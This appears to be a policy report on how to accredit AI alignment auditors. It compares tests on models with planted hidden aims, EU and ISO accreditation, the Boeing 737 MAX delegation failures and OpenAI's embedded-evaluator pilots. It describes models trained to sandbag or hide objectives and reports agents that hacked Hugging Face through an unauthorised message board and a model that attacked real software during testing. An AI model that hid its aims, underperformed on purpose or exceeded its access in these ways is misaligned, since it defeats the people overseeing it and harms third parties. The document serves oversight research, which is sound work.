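**Secrecy.** AuditBench's models, training data and list of habits are public, so they are good for practice but useless for an exam. Publication also causes problems when testing AI auditors, because later ones may have been trained on descriptions of old test models. New test models should therefore have new aims, not just new versions of old ones. The people who build the models should not work for any of the organisations taking the test. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, suggested earlier as an independent provider, would have to hire or borrow such people.

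**Cost.** Making a planted model does not require training a frontier model from scratch. AuditBench's creators added small sets of trained weights to an existing public model. Most of the cost would be people's time. The following estimate assumes $150 an hour, 40 hours to design, build and check each model, and two examiners who spend three hours each on every report:

| Cost over two years | Hours | Cost |
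| --- | --- | --- |
| Building 30 models, shared by six organisations | 1,200 in total | $30,000 each |
| Taking the test | 240 per organisation | $36,000 each |
| Marking | 180 per organisation | $27,000 each |
| Total, before computing costs | | $93,000 each |

That is affordable for an organisation with dozens of staff but a lot for a new one. Eight hours per model is also short, since UK AISI's auditors averaged 32 person-hours per model in the first phase and still did badly. At 32 hours per model, taking the test would cost $144,000 and the total would be about $200,000. The short version measures how well an auditor screens many models, so the accreditor should also set one full-length audit in the two years and judge the auditor's reasoning in detail.

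### Are planted aims like natural ones?

The main objection to these tests is that an objective planted by researchers may be much easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training. If so, an auditor's score would be weak evidence of how well they would do in a real audit.

There is good evidence that some planted objectives are too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 planted models with the models they started from. The differences in internal activity revealed what a model had been trained to do, even when it was processing unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects and would probably leave weaker and more scattered traces. Outside auditors also rarely have a clean copy of a frontier model to compare with, so the test organiser should not supply one.

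Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The results from four tools for reading internal activity still varied widely with the training method. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training, often produced the models that were hardest to read. These models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Even so, the results suggest that scores on the usual planted models are probably too optimistic.

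Other planted objectives may be too hard to find. UK AISI's researchers directly trained their models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might leave evidence in its written reasoning. Damage from training can also hide an objective. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models more gently, one tool for reading internal activity tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most from the damage.

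A common reply is that test models need not be realistic if they are hard enough to audit. In the discussion of *Three types of model organism*, a commenter describes "worst-case" models as a way to set an upper limit on the difficulty of a problem. An auditor who can find the best-hidden planted objective should also be able to find an easier one that arose naturally.

This argument is reasonable, but it relies on difficulty being a single scale. UK AISI's Cedar was very hard to catch by reading its answers, yet one training example exposed it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags because of its own goals might not be so easy to unlock. Cedar could therefore be harder than a natural case for one auditor and easier for another, depending on their methods. AuditBench also found that tools that helped on one kind of model hurt on another, so even a ranking of auditors might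 change if the models changed.

The test is still useful despite this objection, but it limits what an accreditor can conclude. There is little reason to trust an organisation with a frontier model if it cannot find aims planted by a method known to leave obvious traces, but finding them all only meets a minimum standard. The accreditor should therefore report scores separately for each training method, with special attention to the most realistic ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for more natural planted models, and an accreditor would be a sensible funder of that research.

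Developers could contribute models with faults that nobody planted. They sometimes discover an unintended habit in an internal version of a model and fix it before release. If they kept a copy of the unfixed version and told only the test organiser about the habit, auditors could try to find it. Comparing auditors' scores on these models with their scores on models with planted objectives would be the most direct test of the objection. A few cases would not settle it, and they would cover only faults that developers had found. Evaluation awareness would also remain a problem.

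### Who earns the certificate: the person, the team or the software?

Scores in these games depend heavily on the software. A better tool raised the AuditBench investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58%, and pooling many runs roughly tripled the success rate of Anthropic's agent. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, which gave half marks for partial findings, AI-assisted people scored 22% on identifying sabotage, while Claude Fable 5.1 working alone scored 37% and GPT-6 Astra 33%. The people had mostly used older models, and there were so few projects that the gap could be due to chance, but accreditors can no longer assume that a human auditor is more skilled than the AI assisting them.

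In Anthropic's sabotage game, the automated agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the evidence on the other two models got lost in its summary of thousands of transcripts. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An accreditor could test how well auditors do this, though better software may soon do it too.

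It is harder to tell which people are good auditors. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors the right answer after each audit, but later audits were no better than earlier ones. Among the 15 people who described their background and had a usable score, experience in machine learning or AI safety was not clearly related to performance. The groups were too small to show that experience is useless. Still, the results suggest that a certificate based on one person's audits of a handful of models with planted objectives would mostly reflect luck and the software that person used.

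Working separately helped more. When Shenoy and colleagues combined the best findings from two people's audits, the score rose from 22% to 34%, and combining every audit of a project raised it to 47%. Three separate half-hour audits also found more of the major problems than one 90-minute audit. These gains assume that someone can tell correct findings from wrong ones, which is a large part of the job. An audit organisation could try this approach by having two people examine a model independently before a third compares their conclusions.

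The result should therefore belong to the organisation and cover a named combination of staff roles, software and access. Individuals would still qualify through supervised audits and a practical exam. The test organiser should also run the organisation's software on the same models without staff. If the software scored 40% alone and 75% with the full team, clients would know that the staff they were paying for improved the result. If the scores were the same, the accreditor should ask what the staff contributed.

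When an organisation changes its main AI investigator, it should have to test the new one on fresh models before relying on the old score. This would be quick, because software can examine 30 models in parallel. A change of staff is harder to test, so the accreditor could require a full retest if, for example, more than half of the people who took the last test have left. Without such a rule, one resignation could leave an organisation with a certificate that its remaining staff had not earned, because the field has so few experienced auditors.

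## Accrediting audit organisations: EU notified bodies and ISO certifiers

A good score on models with planted hidden aims shows that an organisation can find such aims under test conditions. An accreditor also has to judge its work for real clients, including whether it assigns the right people, keeps its evidence and refuses to soften reports. Accreditors already do this for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, and the EU requires similar checks on the bodies that assess some AI systems. Most of their procedure would suit alignment audit organisations. The witness audit, in which the accreditor watches the organisation at work, is the hard part because the assessor has to be able to recognise a good alignment audit.

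### How an accreditor approves an organisation

In the EU, private firms check products, and a single non-profit public authority in each country checks the firms, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain. All four authors work for the German authority. Accreditors in most countries follow the same international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and a typical accreditation goes like this:

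1. **Application.** The organisation states exactly which work it wants accreditation for (its "scope") and submits its procedures, staff records and evidence of independence.
2. **Document review.** Assessors compare these papers with the standard for that kind of work.
3. **Office assessment.** Assessors interview staff and follow some finished jobs through the files, from the contract to the final report.
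4. **Witness audit.** Assessors watch a team do a real job for a client, without helping.
5. **Decision.** The organisation fixes any problems. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit it.
6. **Surveillance.** The accreditor comes back at least every two years and repeats the full assessment at least every five.
7. **Withdrawal.** If standards slip, the accreditor can narrow the scope, suspend the accreditation or withdraw it.

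Reviewing documents and watching tests reveal different faults. Before the July 2026 hacking incident, UK AISI normally left internet access on during tests of that kind. A document review would have missed the risk if the written procedure didn't mention the network. An assessor who watched a test and asked what the model could reach would have had a better chance of noticing it.

Accreditors also assess one another so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others. According to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individuals, Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced two older bodies in running this arrangement in January 2026.

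### Certificates for AI management systems

The best-known accredited AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records a company uses to run its AI work. A certifier checks that the company has these and uses them.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. The audit team must understand how companies build and use AI systems, what can go wrong, how to assess the effects on people, and which laws apply. Certifiers must also allow enough time for the audit.

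Accreditors began accrediting ISO 42001 certifiers before ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025. Sensiba, an American accounting and assurance firm, says that the US accreditor ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. ANAB could start early because certifiers had checked management systems for information security and quality for decades and much of the work was the same, whereas alignment auditors have no comparable earlier practice to build on.

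An ISO 42001 certificate provides little information about a model's aims, because the certifier examines the company's processes and doesn't test the model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an accredited ISO 42001 certificate. Eighteen months later, Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during UK AISI's test. A company can assess risks carefully, keep good records and still train a model that behaves badly. The certificate is mainly useful for reviewing company controls, where an auditor could rely on it for routine matters and use the time saved to examine incidents and monitoring.

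ISO/IEC 42006 would therefore be the wrong standard for accrediting an alignment audit organisation, and two older standards fit better. ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories, requires validated methods and a way to compare results with other laboratories, which would suit behavioural tests. ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies, allows for professional judgement, which an auditor needs to turn many findings into one conclusion. An accreditor could start with 17020 and add 17025's validation requirements for each test the organisation relies on.

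### AIUC-1, a private scheme

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing the AI itself. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents. An auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make it misbehave, before the company gets a certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

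Sensiba is provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor and will be fully accredited once the witness audit now under way is complete. Schellman and the accounting firms BDO and Grant Thornton are also AIUC-1 auditors.

These details come from Sensiba's announcement, which is also an advertisement. Sensiba has a financial interest in promoting AIUC-1, which it calls "the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents today". AIUC has a financial interest too, because it writes the standard and sells insurance to the kind of company that seeks the certificate. An insurer has good reason to want accurate audits, since it pays when an insured agent causes damage. But it also wants customers, and a start-up insurer may feel pressure to attract them years before its first large claim.

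Alignment auditors could copy the quarterly updates and the provisional status, but the tests don't measure alignment. They use adversarial prompts to check whether an agent's safeguards hold under attack, and an agent with a hidden aim might withstand every attack.

### What the EU asks of notified bodies

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, before anyone can sell them. Notified bodies do some of these assessments. They get their name from the last step of their approval, when a national authority that has verified and designated a body officially notifies the European Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

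Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. Even among high-risk systems, they assess only some:

| System or model | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, or the developer itself if it fully applies official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing | The developer itself | 2 December 2027 |
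| Safety-related AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own rules require, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The developer, with outside evaluators if it follows the Code of Practice (below) | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

Jacobs and colleagues show that the EU AI Act requires internal control for hiring and education systems, which means the developer checks its own work. Verma and colleagues instead include these systems among those that notified bodies audit.

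The requirements for notified bodies are in Article 31 of the act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with this year's changes marked. The main ones are:

- **Independence.** The body must be independent of the developer, of the developer's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not do consultancy that could compromise its judgement.
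- **Staff.** It must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. If it subcontracts work, its own staff must be able to judge the result.
- **Insurance.** It must have liability insurance, unless its member state accepts the liability.
- **Confidentiality.** Staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the authorities that supervise them.

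Alignment auditors would find some of these rules difficult. METR, for example, gets free use of models from several competing developers. Article 31 lets a body use the systems it assesses if it needs them for its work, but doesn't specify whether it may accept free access. The consultancy rule would force an organisation to choose between auditing a developer and lending it experts, which seems right. Insurance would be hard to price because nobody can set an upper limit on the damage from a model's hidden aim that an auditor missed. An accreditor could at least require cover for ordinary negligence, such as leaking a developer's secrets.

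The staff rule is as vague as Illinois's "demonstrated competence", but someone checks in advance whether applicants meet it. An applicant usually shows its national authority an accreditation certificate. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the applicant relied on other evidence.

The EU also now requires the authority to specify what each body is competent to assess, using a list of codes. Separate sets of codes cover the product, biometric uses and the underlying AI technology. An alignment accreditor could put Brundage and colleagues' endorsements into practice the same way, with separate codes for behavioural tests, analysis of model internals, training records and company controls.

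Jacobs and colleagues criticise how the act relies on older product laws. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if those laws already require an outside assessment of the product, and they were not written with AI in mind. Other scholars object that notified bodies are private firms under contract to the companies they assess.

### Later deadlines and few designated bodies

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to the dates in the table because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). Only in June had European standards bodies approved the first standard written for the act, which covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

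For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies already notified under product laws may assess AI in those products, provided an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Act's rules for AI in these products start.

Probably no bodies, or almost none, had been designated under the act by late 2026. The Commission has to publish an up-to-date list, but nobody seems to have reported a count. After the EU agreed the new dates, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation could not begin until the EU and member states had adopted further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. Team-NB's members have an interest in faster designation because they want the work, but they also know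 how long the process takes. They had already warned in October 2025 of a shortage of bodies, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*.

The EU could not get a notified-body system for AI running within two years, even though it had a legal template, established accreditors and decades of experience with notified bodies. That is a discouraging precedent for California, which has given itself less than sixteen months to write criteria for its own designated auditors.

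Some certifiers would also like to work on frontier models. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, calls in *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* for independent tests of frontier AI and for building the expertise to do them. Its members would be obvious candidates because they know how to run an impartial inspection, but they would have to hire or train people who can investigate a model's aims.

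### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

The European Commission directly supervises developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following its voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which Meta refused to sign that year.

The code's safety chapter is closer to alignment auditing than anything in the American state laws. It applies to the most capable models and requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, which it says may come from misalignment, deception or power-seeking. Signatories must also consider whether a model tends to resist changes to its goals or collude with other AI systems.

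Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for these risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the conditions. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise, gained through academic or professional work, and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Developers must give them adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, all of which could help an alignment auditor.

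The code defines an evaluator as independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and the developer does not control its conclusions. The word "operational" may matter for alignment auditors, because an organisation that runs its audits on software powered by a developer's free models might struggle to continue without them.

A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases.

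**The model is similarly safe or safer.** The developer compares the new model with an older "safe reference model" whose risks are acceptable and which it knows well. The new model must pass three tests for the risk in question:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
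3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

This works reasonably well for a risk such as help with biological weapons, which depends heavily on the model's ability, but badly for hidden aims. A new model could have a dangerous aim and the same benchmark scores as its predecessor, and the developer would qualify for the exemption because it had not noticed the aim. The Commission should probably not accept this exemption for loss of control when the developer has changed how it trains the model.

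**No evaluator is available.** The developer made reasonable efforts but could not secure a qualified one. This excuse is believable when only a few organisations do the work. An accreditor could weaken it by publishing a list of accredited organisations, because a developer would then have to explain why it could not use any of them.

Outside assessment was arguably the most contested measure while experts drafted the code, according to interface, a European think tank that supported it, and this may help explain the exemptions. Under the code, the developer picks the evaluator and judges its qualifications, much as in Illinois. The Commission can now demand access to models and check them itself, but the unit that would do so had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

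### What an accreditor would need to witness an alignment audit

With a few specialists to advise it, an accreditor could now process an alignment audit organisation's application, review its documents and assess its office. It would need several more things to conduct the witness audit.

An accreditor that witnesses an audit sees the frontier developer's secrets, so it needs the developer's consent. The Illinois act gives access to the auditor but not to the auditor's accreditor. Audit organisations should therefore include the accreditor's right to attend in their contracts with developers, just as British penetration testers include the government's right to see their reports.

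Accreditation assessments need two kinds of assessor. One should know accreditation and be used to observing without interfering. The other should have led alignment audits and should not work for the developer, the applicant, or a close competitor of either. Recently retired auditors, academics and government staff from another country are the most likely candidates for the second role.

The EU code is a good starting point for accreditation criteria. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). Nobody can yet confirm that an alignment audit has external validity, but an assessor can check whether the audit team recorded how its tests differed from real use and limited its conclusions to match.

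**A plan for what to watch.** Nobody could usefully watch a whole alignment audit, because software does much of the testing. The assessor should attend four stages:

| Stage | What the assessor looks for | A serious fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The team chooses tests for this model and asks for the access it needs | It reuses old tests without checking whether the model recognises them |
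| Investigation | People read transcripts and follow up odd results | Staff accept the AI judge's scores unread |
| Discussion with the developer | The team listens to corrections of fact and records them | It drops a finding without new evidence |
| Conclusion | Each claim rests on evidence the assessor can trace | The report says the model is safe when the tests merely found no problem |

The assessor should also read a random sample of transcripts from the automated tests. If the AI judge had wrongly passed 5% of them, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake. If the judge had wrongly passed 1%, the chance would be only 45%, so the assessor should read more when a rare failure would be serious.

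Auditors will probably take more care when an assessor is watching, as laboratories do with samples they know are tests. The accreditor should therefore choose which audit to witness. It should also pick one or two finished audits it did not witness from the files, without warning, and trace their conclusions back to the evidence.

The accreditor would have few audits to witness. METR has published an evaluation done with a developer about once every three and a half months, so witnessing one a year would cover more than a quarter of them. This would be a heavy burden on the organisation, but it would give the accreditor a much better sample than it gets from a certifier with hundreds of clients.

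A good witness audit shows that the team worked well, but the team's conclusion about the model could still be wrong. The accreditor should therefore require a good witness audit and a pass on planted models, without letting a strong result in one make up for a failure in the other.

Developers may refuse to admit an unaccredited auditor, but the accreditor cannot witness a new organisation's audit until a developer admits it. Provisional accreditation, as in AIUC-1, is a reasonable solution. An organisation that had passed the document review, the office assessment and the test on planted models could carry out its first two audits under provisional status, with an assessor present at both. The accreditor's public list should show that status clearly, and it should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 18 months.

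## Auditors inside the company: aviation delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

An accredited organisation may do careful work and still go easy on a company it depends on. The risk grows when its auditors work inside that company, as evaluators are starting to do at OpenAI. American aviation has long used a more extreme arrangement, in which a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of an aircraft on the government's behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. Embedded AI evaluators are better placed than Boeing's staff because the developer doesn't employ them, but the developer still controls what they see and often pays for their computing.

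### Why the regulator lets Boeing check Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. For more than 70 years, federal law has let the regulator delegate some of this work to private individuals. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers. Since adopting a new rule in 2005, it can instead authorise a whole company, which selects the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing received this authority in 2009. By the time it was building the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had delegated powers, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

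The FAA delegates for three reasons. Boeing's engineers know the design better than any outsider, the government would struggle to pay for enough engineers of its own, and manufacturers would have to wait for the government's engineers to do the work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An AI regulator would face the same pressures.

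### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

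The FAA delegated more of the certification as the project went on. By November 2016, Boeing's delegated staff were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Earlier that year, Boeing had expanded MCAS so that it could act at low speeds and move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

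The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It describes several occasions on which Boeing kept information from the FAA or played down its importance:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the delegated staff knew about the test, but the FAA did not.
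- In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a delegated employee agreed.
- In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know how powerful it had become.

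The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of delegated staff, in which 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. But when almost a third of the staff doing the checking are afraid to report pressure, cases where it does change a decision are likely to go unreported.

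On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain did not mention cutting the power in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the recovery work.

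The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and "regulatory capture" of the FAA. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system worked and that the FAA should keep it, with improvements. Some of the failures could also have happened if the FAA had employed every checker itself. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

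Delegation seems to have removed a chance to catch the bad design rather than caused it. The people who knew the relevant facts had a formal duty to the FAA, but Boeing set their pay and managed their careers. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If they were right, following the rules was not enough to make the aircraft safe, and an AI audit that checks only compliance has the same weakness.

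### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but added several protections:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a maker of large aircraft chooses for delegated work.
- Those employees may contact the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with them can face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including ones that act without a command from the pilot.
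- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical new features.

The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But the panel said managers could still retaliate against the unit's employees, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work first in a downturn. This weakness remained three years after the reform because Congress had let Boeing continue to employ its own inspectors.

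The FAA has since given Boeing some of its powers back. In May 2025 it renewed the company's delegation for three years. It had stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This compromise is useful because the FAA can compare its own inspections with Boeing's. An accreditor could similarly have an outside team repeat part of an embedded auditor's work.

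### The proposals to embed evaluators

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such testers also cannot see how a company monitors its models.

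On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI and proposed embedded evaluators as a way to verify it (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted by Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Krywko reports the terms Anthropic would offer:

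- **Access.** Evaluators would see about as much as the company's own risk teams.
- **Publication.** They would have the right to publish their findings.
- **Redaction.** Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day.

Six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

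1. Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control. A developer does not own or govern them, they do no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are temporary and protect only certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
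4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

These conditions are good, and stricter than the Illinois act's rules on independence. But the letter does not say who should pay, so its promise of continued funding will be hard to keep. Many of the signatories also lead organisations that could do the work, which doesn't make the conditions wrong but is a reason to have someone else enforce them.

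### Will evaluators go native?

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to have access, above all, to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he told Krywko that auditors who have a badge and a desk and join staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the developer's right to redact. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

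*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the problem starts before evaluators get their badges. Many of the Forum's members have grown with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of AI safety research, and the same people hold roles at several of the organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and was its chief operating officer. Dattani was also a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. The chief executive of another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

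Money from a donor who is worried about AI gives an evaluator little reason to flatter OpenAI. If anything, it might encourage the evaluator to exaggerate a danger. Evaluators who used to work for a developer, or hope to, have a more direct conflict of interest. Overlaps between organisations matter most when an accreditor needs independent second opinions, because two auditors with the same adviser and donor may share blind spots.

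There is some evidence against capture so far. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that a recent METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published it. But such reports come from organisations in the first months of closer access, with many people watching, whereas Boeing's delegation had been running for years before the MAX entered service.

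### What OpenAI has agreed to so far

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced the first group of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms are better than those of most earlier outside tests but fall well short of what Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models (at least one of them for internal use only), their raw chains of thought and many past transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves each team member and decides any request for more access. Transluce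 says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This is much broader than the Forum's condition, since almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which may be the riskiest ones. It can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, so Transluce presumably accepted these terms as a first step.

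Apollo Research has somewhat more freedom. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

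METR will choose its own priorities within an agreed scope, which is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks "a lot like" contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. An accreditor should treat Goodfire's work as help for the developer, not as an independent audit.

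Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some limits are reasonable in a pilot, but the rule about unlisted employees is hard to defend, because an employee with a worry about management won't want management to know about the conversation.

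### Who employs, pays and can replace the auditor

| Auditor | Employer | Who pays | Who chooses the individuals | Who can remove or replace them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's delegated staff before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA |
| Boeing's delegated staff now | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing or the FAA |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The NRC | The NRC, which bills the plant | The NRC | The NRC |
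| Transluce's team at OpenAI | Transluce | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI pays for computing | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Transluce; OpenAI can refuse further access |
| Auditors under the Illinois act | The audit organisation | The developer | The audit organisation | The developer can hire another organisation the next year |

OpenAI cannot cut a Transluce researcher's salary or put them first in line for redundancy, so the expert panel's main worry about Boeing does not apply. The closest match to Boeing's delegated staff is the in-house team that the White House accord requires to check each company's controls. Embedded evaluators depend instead on being invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A harsh report in January could make those negotiations harder.

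Auditors also depend on a company when it gives them free computing. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face hack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. Stan (2026) writes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI provided the credits free and that the investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

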